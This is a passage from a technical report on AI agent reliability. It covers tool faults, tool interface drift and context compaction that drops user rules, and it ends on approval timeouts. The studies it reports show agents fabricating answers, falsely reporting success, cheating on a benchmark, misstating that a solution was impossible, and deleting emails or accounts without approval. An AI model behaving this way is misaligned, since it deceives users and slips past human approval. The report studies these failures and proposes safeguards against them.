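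A more promising explanation is that the studies counted different things. Kraishan's judge relied on what the agent wrote. A reasoning model could spot a bad result in its private thinking and switch to another approach without mentioning it, and the judge would record that it noticed nothing. This would fit with the reasoning models changing their next action after a fault 10 points more often than their siblings. However, they didn't recover more often, as they should have if they were solving the problem without reporting it.

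In both experiments, reasoning had little effect on whether agents succeeded, but it changed what they said or did when a tool failed. Removing the chain of thought left the share of correct answers almost unchanged (45.6% and 45.5%), and the extra fabrications replaced honest failures.

The studies also used different comparison groups. Kraishan told every model to work step by step, so the ordinary models could write out their reasoning between tool calls. Kaynar and colleagues compared written reasoning with none. Writing a sentence or two about each result may help an agent catch bad data, while adding a long private deliberation may not help further or may shift the agent's attention to planning its next move.

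These last two differences in design could account for most of the disagreement, but no experiment has tested them directly. The evidence that reasoning models notice fewer faults is also thin, because it comes from three pairs of models and only the Qwen pair shows a clear effect. A better test would run one model on the same faults with no written reasoning, with brief reasoning and with long thinking, and grade both its reaction to the fault and its final answer. Until then, developers have no good reason to assume that a reasoning model will be safer when tools fail, but they have some reason to keep an agent's written reasoning even if removing it would save money.

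## Tests and code inspection of changed tool interfaces

Suppose the maintainers of the shop's refund tool rename its "amount" field to "refund_amount". The tool still works, but an agent built against the old version may get refunds wrong. This kind of interface drift comes in four forms.

| What changes | Example for the refund tool | Does an old call still fit the schema? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The text gains an example with an outdated field name | Yes |
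| Schema | "amount" becomes "refund_amount" | Not if the new field is required |
| Set of tools | A similar tool for store credit appears | Yes, unless the old tool has gone |
| Behaviour behind an unchanged schema | 40 used to mean dollars and now means cents | Yes |

### What changes in real releases

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) ran 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and compared successive releases. It found 1,197 changes to existing tools' input schemas, 807 changes to only a tool's description or title, and 907 new tools. The sample isn't random, and popular third-party servers account for nearly all the schema changes.

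The mix of changes depends on how a server is distributed. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), description edits and new tools were the most common changes in servers that users install as packages, while hosted servers more often adjusted individual parameters. Tools also disappear. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) told users of its MCP server that a missing tool had probably been merged into another or moved out of the default set. Two weeks later, GitHub (2025) replaced several tools for reviewing code changes with a single tool whose "method" parameter selects the operation.

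Ameur and colleagues found that 580 of the 1,197 schema changes still accepted every old call, but 412 of those 580 also let the agent send something it couldn't send before. For example, Desktop Commander, a tool for running commands, added a "shell" argument that selects the program that interprets the command. A rule about permitted commands that was written for one interpreter therefore no longer determines what will run, and the agent's operating envelope has grown without anyone deciding that it should. The researchers also examined eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools. They could determine what happens after such a change in six of them, and none of the six asked the user to approve the tool again.

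These counts show that tools change often and in ways that matter, but measuring how often an agent then does something wrong takes an experiment.

### Changes that leave the tool's work alone

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, describe what the model sees of a tool as I = (d, s, C), where d is the description, s the schema and C the set of tools on offer. Drift is an operator that turns I into a new interface:

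Δ = δ_c ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d

The operators apply from right to left. With the renamed refund field, they might do the following:

- δ_d edits the description. It adds an example that still uses "amount".
- δ_s edits the schema, which now requires "refund_amount".
- δ_c edits the set of tools. It adds a store-credit tool with a description much like the refund tool's.

The tool itself does the same work throughout, so this definition leaves out changes in behaviour.

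The researchers applied each operator separately to 300 tasks, using a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 76.0 | 74.7 | 1.3 |
| Schema only | 76.7 | 76.0 | 0.7 |
| Set of tools only | 75.7 | 71.0 | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3 | 71.3 | 5.0 |

The "before" scores differ by up to a point even though those tasks hadn't changed, so the losses from description and schema changes may be noise. The loss from the extra tool looks real, but every task originally offered only one tool, so the model didn't have to choose between tools until a second was added. An agent that already chooses from twenty tools might be affected less by one more.

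Their repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, checks each call against the current schema before it runs. If the call is invalid, the model receives a list of the errors and one chance to rewrite it. If the call names no tool, the model first chooses again from the available tools. Under drift, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on the 300 tasks, and from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 others with heavier drift. In comparison runs, asking the model again without the error list gave only 72.7% and 61.0%. The repairs broke no correct calls but used a third to a half more tokens.

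Part of the gain came from fixing mistakes the model also made before the drift (10 of 29 improvements in the first set and 12 of 45 in the second). How well the method works also depends on the model. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name, and repair recovered only 1 of its 11 drift failures. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points to drift, which left little for repair to recover.

Validation worked well here largely because most failures produced visibly invalid calls. Among tasks that Qwen had solved before the drift, the validator flagged 20 of the 22 new failures in the first set and all 45 in the second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the changes themselves, but six of eleven real changelog entries from Notion and Stripe directly matched their changes to tool descriptions and schemas.

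### Agents that remember the old interface

Renaming a field did almost no harm when the model read the tool's new definition. But many agents also keep records of how they used a tool before, either in the conversation or in notes that the harness loads into later sessions. Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that these records become invalid when an interface changes, and that few systems track which version of the interface a record describes.

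In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a small simulated calendar, task list and mail service. In one run, an agent scheduled a meeting and put the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field to "guests". For the next meeting, the agent received a tool definition that listed "guests", but it wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

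When the documentation was complete, agents new to the task succeeded 88% to 100% of the time. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 49% of the time when the definition they were given showed the change, and less often when it didn't. They wrongly reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

Current experience helped agents most, and outdated experience hurt them most, when the documentation didn't explain what a number meant. For example, it might give task priority as a whole number from 1 to 4 without saying which end is urgent. Agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience. Both meanings of "priority 1" appear in the documentation and MCP servers for Todoist, a real to-do list service.

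Storing the experience outside the conversation reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files that agents wrote for themselves recorded the old field or value. More practice also lowered success after a change, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. Announcing the update raised success only from 46% to 50%.

The services in this experiment never rejected an outdated call, which is harsh, but some live services behave similarly. Xu and colleagues cite SilentProbe, a study of live services in which four of five endpoints ignored an undeclared field without returning an error. Memory can help when outdated calls stop working. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where changes invalidated some of the commands an agent had learned, memory cut one Qwen model's outdated calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76.

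### The same call under two versions

GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates code repositories and takes an optional "private" field. Up to version 1.3, a call that left the field out created a public repository. The GitHub developer SamMorrowDrums (2026) warned in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that agents could accidentally expose source code this way. Version 1.4, which GitHub (2026) published on 17 June, makes the repository private if the field is missing.

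Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, inspected the code of versions 1.3 and 1.4 and ran it unmodified against a recorder that captured requests without creating anything. A call containing only the name "project-x" was valid in both versions, but version 1.3 turned it into a request for a public repository and version 1.4 into a request for a private one. Adding "private: true" produced a request for a private repository in both versions.

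The upgrade made the tool safer, so the danger lies in a call that goes backwards:

1. The harness gets its tool list from version 1.4, whose description explains that a missing field means private.
2. A user asks for a private repository. The model correctly leaves the field out.
3. The harness holds the call until someone approves it.
4. Meanwhile, the operator rolls the server back to version 1.3.
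5. The approval arrives, the harness sends the call, and version 1.3 makes the repository public.

The model, the approver and the server have all followed their rules. An ordinary MCP call includes the tool's name and arguments but not the version whose description the model read, so the server can't detect when that version differs from the one it is running.

Kim and Kang reproduced this with a rollback, and every held call requested a public repository. They also reproduced it without a rollback by running two copies of server version 1.3 and two of version 1.4 behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests across copies. Every call written for version 1.4 that reached a version 1.3 copy requested a public repository. Keeping each session on one copy removed the problem.

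A change notice doesn't correct a call that the model has already written. In a further test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote calls to an invented tool, and the server changed the tool's default while each call awaited permission. The server announced the change, but the harness kept the old arguments, and all 12 calls had the effect of the new default.

In a similar case, version 2.0.0-beta.32 of Microsoft's Azure MCP server added an option for public network access that is off by default, whereas beta.31 always turns access on. In 30 paired tests, calls that omitted the option produced a resource closed to public access with beta.32 and an open one with beta.31. Explicitly choosing the safe setting works for GitHub but not here, because beta.31 doesn't use the option.

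In both cases the tool's published definition changed along with its behaviour, so a client that compared definitions would have had a warning. Kim and Kang also found changes in behaviour that the definition did not reflect. Two versions of a reference server for Git, the version-control program, had the same relevant definition, but one let a crafted argument create a file and the other rejected it. Similarly, version 0.22.2 of the database server DBHub let a call change data in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call.

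The code in these cases is real, but Kim and Kang arranged the routing and the rollbacks themselves. Their results prove that the path exists but don't show how often a company's calls take it.

### Tying a call to the version that shaped it

Kim and Kang propose a rule they call formation-consistent dispatch. When the model writes call i, a gateway in front of the servers records e_s, the version whose description the model saw. It may also record one successor that has passed a check for this particular call. Together they form the set of versions allowed to run it:

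A_i⁰ = {e_s} ∪ S_i

where S_i is either empty or contains that one successor. If A_i(t) is the set still allowed at time t, then for any later time t₂ ≥ t₁

A_i(t₂) ⊆ A_i(t₁) ⊆ A_i⁰

The set of allowed versions can shrink, for instance when an operator withdraws one, but it cannot grow. The successor may run the call only after the original version has retired and its unfinished work is settled. If no allowed version remains, the call stops, and the model has to write a new call that goes through approval again.

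An analysis program examines the successor's source code to work out what the successor could do with these exact arguments. The gateway accepts the successor only if every possible effect fits what was approved. For "project-x", the only approved effect is creating one repository with visibility no broader than private.

To test the rule, Kim and Kang retired version 1.4 while six calls were waiting, leaving only version 1.3. Three calls included "private: true" and three omitted the field.

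| Policy | Calls completed with "private: true" | Calls completed with the field missing | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the exact version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse version 1.3 for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Allow version 1.3 for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Six calls are enough to demonstrate the logic, since the software behaves the same way each time, but coverage is a harder problem. The researchers wrote analysis profiles for four tools and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles handled 29 without changes and passed three to a human because the code had been reorganised. The gateway relies on each profile, so it will miss any effect the profile's author overlooked. The operator also needs to control the route to the server, which a shop usually can't do when another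 company runs its payment tool.

### Code repairs that pass their checks

When an interface changes, the programs that use it need updating, and developers may ask a model to do this. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a wrong repair passes the check before release. Its 73 tasks draw on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. Some of these changes cause an error, while others only alter a result. For example, Python's sum function became more accurate, so its totals stopped matching those in an old ledger.

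A release check typically runs the repaired program on an ordinary input and tests the output, which can easily miss a change in the software. For example, two refunds of $20 add up to the same total in old and new Python, but ten amounts of $0.10 don't. The researchers therefore used the release note to write one additional input for each task that would exercise the documented change. They took the expected output from the old program running on the old software, and used hidden tests to determine which repairs were correct.

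The first experiment covered every repair that could be assembled from a fixed menu of code fragments. The ordinary check passed 41% of the wrong repairs, and adding the extra input cut this to 6.5%. The 41% figure depends on the menu, since a larger menu gave 28%. In a later experiment, three models wrote whole programs instead.

| Model | Wrong programs that ran without an error | Passed on ordinary input | Passed with the extra input as well |
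|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 52% | 11% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65 | 65% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 | 71% | 48% |

These are shares of the wrong programs, averaged over the documented changes, not of all repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest of the three, made few mistakes, and with the extra input only 5.8% of its attempts ended in a wrong release. But its mistakes were hard to catch. This finding rests on only nine of the documented changes, so it may not hold up.

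A model can write useful test inputs from the release note, but it shouldn't decide which old results still count. With three inputs from GPT-5.6 Luna, the check passed 7% of the wrong repairs on the original menu. This rose to 16% when the check used only the inputs whose old output the model classified as still valid, because the model tended to exclude the inputs that exposed the change.

### Which check catches which change

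Schema validation catches a missing required field, a value of the wrong type or a tool that no longer exists. It catches an outdated field name only if the schema forbids unknown fields. It can't catch a valid call to the wrong tool, a changed default or a number whose meaning has changed. The SilentProbe figures that Xu and colleagues cite are consistent with this. Violations of machine-checkable rules never failed silently (0 of 111 rules), whereas violations of rules stated only in prose usually did (44 of 61).

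| Change | Does validating the call catch it? | What else could catch or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Required field renamed, tool removed | Yes, against the current schema | An up-to-date tool list |
| Similar tool added | No | Pinning the tool list, or testing which tool the agent picks |
| Optional argument that widens the agent's powers | No | Comparing the old and new schemas |
| Changed default for a missing field | No | Pinning the server version, or reading back the result |
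| New behaviour, same definition | No | Pinning the server version, or a behavioural test |

A client can pin a tool's definition, so that any edit to it requires a new approval. For the servers that Ameur and colleagues examined, this would have required 2,004 approvals over 21 months, or 1,197 if the client ignored changes to descriptions. Their own rule, which requires approval only when a schema change might let the agent do more, needed 645. They worry that even this many would lead people to approve without reading. Pinning also doesn't help when a tool's behaviour changes but its definition stays the same.

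A developer can instead pin the server software and run a fixed version. That would have kept the GitHub default stable, but it would also have preserved the DBHub flaw. It does nothing about a remote service that the server calls, and a shop can't pin a server that another company hosts. (An operating envelope could at least tighten its limits when it meets an unrecognised version.)

Behavioural tests can catch some of the remaining changes. The shop could regularly send a $1 refund to a test account and read back what the payment system recorded. Reading back also works during a task. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents that made an outdated call and then checked the stored result corrected it in 94 of 97 runs. But a $1 test won't reveal a change that affects only refunds above $500. If an outside company makes such a change without changing the tool's definition, the developer won't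 know until someone notices a wrong refund.

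## Evidence on truncated and lost context

An agent can lose one of its instructions while all its tools are working. If the harness removes a rule from the context, the model can't follow it. This differs from the general decline in quality over long sessions, where a model may overlook a rule that is still in its context.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separated the effect of losing a rule from the effect of a long context. The model GLM-5.1 never broke a company rule when it had the full conversation. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when it had a summary that left out the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The full conversation was only 5,900 tokens long, so length alone could still do harm in much longer sessions.

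### How a harness removes context

**Dropping the oldest messages.** The harness keeps the most recent messages and deletes the rest. This takes little compute and needs no model, but people often state their rules at the start, so those rules are deleted first.

Codex compacts its context by replacing the history with a summary. The model writes the summary before the next request arrives, so it can't choose what to keep based on that request, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. In Codex, Claude Code and several other agents, each summary builds on the previous one. If one summary omits a rule, later summaries will usually omit it too unless someone repeats the rule.

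**Clearing old tool results.** *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaces older results with a short placeholder. This method keeps the user's messages but may remove a policy that the agent read from a file. The placeholder at least shows that something is missing, while a truncated result often doesn't.

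Suppose an employee at the shop asks an agent to clean up 3,000 customer accounts:

1. The employee writes, "Find the duplicate accounts, but ask before deleting any."
2. The agent finds 12 duplicates and asks. The employee agrees, and the agent deletes them.
3. Account data fills the context window, so the harness replaces the conversation with a summary: "Task: remove duplicate accounts. 1,200 of 3,000 checked, 12 deleted. Next: account 1,201."
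4. The employee writes "continue".
5. The agent finds another duplicate and deletes it without asking.

Every tool call succeeds, and the agent resumes at the right account. The only sign of trouble is a question that it doesn't ask.

### How often rules disappear

Chen's main experiment tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task had a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and ended with a request that would break it. No model broke a rule when the full conversation was in context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rules. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with 27 runs per model.

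These summaries were deliberately short. When Chen varied the word limit, violations rose from 7% at 300 words to 28% at 15. The 30% figure therefore comes from harsh compression and may overstate the risk with longer summaries.

Violations rose most for arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, where they increased by 50 percentage points. They increased by only 6 points for safety rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing private data. The refund agent's 30-day limit is also vulnerable because it is a company rule that no model would guess.

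Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the acting model broke a company rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the rule in about half of runs when another model wrote its summaries, so its good record came mostly from the summaries it wrote itself. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure and the agent doesn't. That goes a little too far, because Claude did much better than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, though each pairing of agent and summariser had only 15 runs.

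Dropping the oldest messages led to more violations than summarising them (38% against 26%). Keeping the first and last messages led to none, but the rule always came at the start. This method would not protect a rule that a user adds halfway through a session.

### An inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The harness compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then wrote something like "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those and in 28 of the other 75.

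The comparison with the period before compaction isn't quite fair, because an agent could take "continue" as permission. A further test, in which the user repeated the rule after compaction, provides a better comparison. Repeating the rule reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions still occurred perhaps because some summaries had also turned "suggest deletions" into "delete".

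In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long conversations and checked whether they survived compaction. On average, the summarisers and other compaction methods kept 17%. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Constraints survived more often when they came late in the conversation or when the user called them important, but they were not reliably kept in either case.

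### Newer models and real sessions

Salle and colleagues tested more capable models on long programming and research tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scores were nearly the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Based on scores alone, compaction would seem harmless.

The summaries preserved the rules less reliably. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program without copying the original, without using the internet and without basing its work on the original's code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93.

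The first summary kept 69% of the rules. If each later summary had independently kept each remaining rule with the same probability, about 2% (0.69¹⁰) would have remained after ten summaries, but 36% did. This is probably because models differ. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, so some runs lost nearly all the rules at once while others kept most of them. Some agents cheated, but they had started before the first compaction, so the study doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating.

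The same researchers examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code. Users had given 269 constraints, and 81% of them were kept in the next summary of the session. The summaries lost 6% of requests for features, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions to leave something alone. With a second model as the judge, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%.

The gap between 81% and 17% probably reflects differences in both the models and the material. Wang and colleagues mainly used small open models, and in two of their three settings they joined separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat an early rule as applying only to a conversation that had ended. But small models also did badly with real material, keeping at most 29% of 126 constraints from GitHub issues. In both studies, rules about how to work were especially likely to be lost.

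### Permissions that nobody gave

Summaries can also introduce false rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared summaries by two small open models with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. In the main follow-up test, 1.2% and 2.4% of the two models' summaries contained a restriction that the record contradicted, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. In one case, a colleague approved a rename and later withdrew the approval, but the summary recorded only the approval.

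Replacing the false permissions with neutral filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set of 48 runs, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11. Chu planned this comparison only after seeing the data, and the tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For the refund agent, though, a false "manager approved" would be worse than a forgotten approval, which only leads the agent to ask again.

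### What current harnesses keep

Harness developers do ask models to include constraints in summaries. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the Codex prompt, which lists "constraints, or user preferences" among the content to include, along with progress and next steps. Salle and colleagues also used a prompt with an instruction to include constraints, but the models still omitted rules.

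The effect of compaction also depends on where a rule is stored. Some frameworks exempt the developer's system message from compaction. When Chen put a rule there, compaction caused no extra violations. When the same rule was elsewhere, compaction increased violations by 50 points for a user's message, 45 for a memory entry and 33 for a tool result.

Joshi (2026) lists less obvious losses in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, based on building one harness and testing ten others by hand. If a person answers by clicking a button, such as a manager clicking "reject", the harness may store the answer as a tool result and drop it, even though it keeps typed messages word for word. Joshi gives no rates for these cases.

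Harnesses also differ in how much they tell the model about the change. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, compared several:

| Harness or add-on | What the model learns about the missing history |
|---|---|
| Pi | A summary has replaced the earlier conversation |
| pi-vcc, an add-on for Pi | Nothing about what is missing, but it has a tool for searching old entries |
| Claude Code | The summary may be out of date, and the full transcript is in a stated place |
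| TC, Woolford and Suzuki's own add-on | Which kinds of content are gone, how far to trust the rest, and how to recover more |

Codex tells the model that another language model wrote the summary, but its notice doesn't list what is missing.

Woolford and Suzuki studied a real session in which a coding agent chose a solution, lost that decision in compaction, built a workaround and wrongly told its user that the original solution was impossible. They reran the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each compaction method. Agents using TC kept to the original plan about twice as often as those using Pi's summary or pi-vcc. All 15 agents run without compaction kept to the plan.

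It isn't clear that the notice helped, because removing TC's guidance text lowered its success only slightly, and the difference could be chance. TC also keeps all the visible messages from the user and the agent, which may matter more than the notice. The main experiment covers one decision in one session.

### Two cases outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete but told it, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She wrote that the agent lost her instruction and began deleting emails.

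Yue's posts are good evidence of what she asked and saw, but the diagnosis that compaction was to blame is also hers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her and describes the deletions as reported. Compaction also doesn't explain why her screenshots show the agent carrying on after she wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", since those messages were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that her instruction was only in the chat, whereas a rule in OpenClaw's memory file would have survived compaction. Wang and colleagues based their inbox experiment on this incident, and their results make Yue's explanation plausible but don't prove it.

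The cause of the second case is better established, because the developer found the faulty code. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug caused Claude Code to clear the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

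Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April but didn't publish a measure of how much worse the agent had performed. Salle and colleagues found that discarding reasoning before each summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark from 0.59 to 0.43 but left Claude Opus 4.6's unchanged. The Claude Code bug was more severe because it could discard reasoning in the middle of a task.

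### Why the agent doesn't notice

A model sees only the prompt it receives. Let H₁ be a conversation that includes "ask before deleting", H₂ the same conversation without it, and C the compaction step. If the rule disappears completely, then

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

When a rule is lost from the context, the model receives the same text as if the rule had never been given, so it can't detect the loss. A tool failure is easier to detect because the call gets no useful answer. Even if the harness has saved the full history, the agent has little reason to search it for a rule that no longer appears in its context.

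The harness has both the old history and the new summary, so it can supply what the model lacks:

- a notice that compaction has happened, with the kinds of content removed and the location of the full record
- a placeholder wherever it has cleared a tool result
- the exact wording of standing rules, copied from their source after every compaction
- a warning if the new summary lacks a rule or contains an approval that isn't in the log

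Copying the rules is the best-supported method. It brought violations to zero for all seven models Chen tested and added about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect constraints from each user message and attached the list to the summary. The list kept over 90% of the constraints, and the agent then gave the compliant answer to 93% to 96% of test questions. Both methods need explicitly stated rules, so they wouldn't preserve a preference the agent had inferred from several corrections.

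The model can still ignore a copied rule, as it did in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions. For deletions and payments, the harness can check for approval in its own code, which summarization cannot alter. It can also record how much of each kind of content it sends with every request. In the Claude Code case, that record would have shown a sudden fall in the amount of earlier reasoning, which the agent could not detect.

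## What happens when no human approver answers

A harness that blocks every refund above $100 until a manager approves it also needs a rule for when the manager doesn't reply. For example, an agent might try to refund $140 for a broken coffee machine while the customer waits in the chat and the manager is on a flight until the evening.

| Rule | What happens to the refund | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
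| Wait indefinitely | The request stays open until the manager lands | The task stalls, and the facts behind the request may change |
| Deny after a time limit | After 15 minutes, the agent tells the customer it can't pay | Good requests fail although nobody has judged them |
| Approve after a time limit | After 15 minutes, the agent pays | The check disappears whenever approvers are busy or away |
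| Pass to another person | The deputy manager gets the request | The deputy may lack the context or authority, or be just as busy |
| Continue with other work | The agent helps other customers in the meantime | Open requests pile up, and later work may depend on them |

Continuing with other work leaves the request open, so the developer also needs a rule for the request itself. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a team of agents that combines the two. When a request times out, it goes to a supervisor with its context, while tasks that don't depend on the answer continue. However, the supervisors are also agents, so they are much easier to reach than a human manager.

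The choice between automatic denial and automatic approval depends on which mistake costs more. If a share q of the unanswered requests are bad, a bad action costs H, and blocking a good one costs D, then approving by default is cheaper only when

q · H < (1 − q) · D

Suppose 5% of large refund requests are wrong and cost the shop $150 each if approved, while blocking a good request costs $5 in goodwill. Approving by default then costs $7.50 per unanswered request on average and denying costs $4.75, so denial is the better default. The shop can estimate q, the share of requests that are wrong, from ordinary days, but q could be much higher than usual if the outage that makes the manager unreachable also gives the agent wrong order data.

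### What current harnesses do

Joshi recommends that a running harness never answer an approval request automatically. Denying the request after a time limit prevents a stall, but it means the harness has answered for the person. The model may also treat the denial as a judgment on the action, and Joshi warns that a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. The harness can instead keep the request open and remind the person once, although the task can still stall.

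Joshi tested ten other harnesses. The tests showed how five of them handle an unanswered request, and four of those five wait indefinitely. The count comes from memory, with no record of versions or dates, so it shows that indefinite waiting is an ordinary design but doesn't establish how common it is.

Joshi has a different rule for work that starts with nobody present, such as a scheduled overnight job. A request for approval would wait forever, so the harness should immediately refuse any action that needs approval and send the model a message that nobody is present. Joshi's own harness did this in every case tried in a self-assessment. The drawback is that developers have to design automated jobs to decide without asking. A shop that ran its refund agent overnight would have to specify in advance which refunds the agent may pay.

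This rule depends on who started the work, so if an employee starts a job and leaves for lunch, the harness still treats the job as watched and keeps any approval request open until the employee comes back.

A harness also has to handle answers that arrive late or go to the wrong request. If the person presses Stop while a request is open, Joshi's harness withdraws the request, rejects any later answer and reports to the model that nobody refused. Otherwise, a late "allow" could run a step from a task that has already ended. Some harnesses keep track of only one "current" request, so they can apply an answer to a request the person never saw. Giving each request its own identifier prevents this.

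Closing the program can cause a similar mix-up. In a case Joshi describes, the program answered an open request with "cancel" as it closed, and the model later read this as a refusal. In the same situation, the refund agent would tell the customer that the manager had said no, when the manager had never seen the request.

### Resuming a call or checking it again

An approval can also arrive after the facts have changed. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial work-order system with 85 tools, 20 of which require approval. When a call needs approval, the system saves the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and the assessed risk. The agent gets an identifier for the pending request and an estimated waiting time, so it can tell the user or do something else. Once the approver agrees, the system restores the saved call and continues from the same point,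 "ensuring no parameter drift".

This protects against the model writing the call again after the manager has agreed, when it could change the amount or the recipient. Pan and Hou also argue that no valid task can stall permanently, but their formal model has no approval step, so the argument doesn't cover an approver who never answers.

In Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, an approval leads to a new check instead. Faramesh is a layer between an agent and its tools that evaluates each proposed action A against a policy P and the current state S of the system:

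Eval(A, P, S) = permit, defer or deny

"Defer" suspends the action until, for example, a manager answers or a time limit passes. The manager's approval becomes part of S, and Faramesh then evaluates the same action again instead of letting it run automatically. If Faramesh can't reach a decision because of a failure, a missing policy or a timeout, it denies the action.

The difference matters when an account balance changes during the wait. Suppose an agent needs to pay an $800 supplier invoice, and the shop's policy requires a manager's approval and a balance of at least $100 after the payment.

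| Time | Event | Balance | Balance if the agent pays the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent asks for approval | $1,000 | $200 |
| 11:00 | The shop's rent goes out | $500 | −$300 |
| 12:00 | The manager approves | $500 | −$300 |

A system that resumes the stored call sends the $800 at noon, which overdraws the account by $300 unless the payment tool or the bank refuses the payment. Faramesh would check the balance rule again and deny the payment, even though the manager had approved it.

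A system can check an action again and still protect against changed parameters. Faramesh ties each decision to a digital fingerprint of the exact action, so approval for one payment doesn't cover a different one. It can also set an expiry time on a permission, after which it must evaluate the action again.

The second check covers only what the policy and the recorded state include. If the customer writes in the afternoon that the coffee machine works after all, Faramesh won't consider that unless someone has recorded it. In Kim and Kang's experiment, a held call to GitHub became a request for a public repository because the server version had changed during the wait. Faramesh would miss such a change too unless its state included the server version. The check also needs working tools. If the balance lookup is down at noon, Faramesh should deny the invoice payment because it can't confirm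 the balance.

In one of Fatmi's tests, the system received a million copies of the same request and did not execute it more than once, so an agent that asks again while it waits shouldn't cause a second payment. In another, 500 simultaneous requests waiting on the same approval all received the same decision, half of them within about 2 milliseconds of the approval.

These tests provide little evidence about absent approvers, because approvals in the simulated workload typically arrived after about 50 milliseconds. Fatmi also guarantees that every action eventually gets a decision, but "defer" counts as a decision. An action could therefore wait forever without breaking the guarantee, unless the developer sets a time limit.

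### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's self-driving cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car that is unsure how to proceed can ask a remote team for advice. The remote operator suggests the safest action but doesn't take control, and the car typically then proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, explains that the cars sometimes ask for confirmation at dark signals. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

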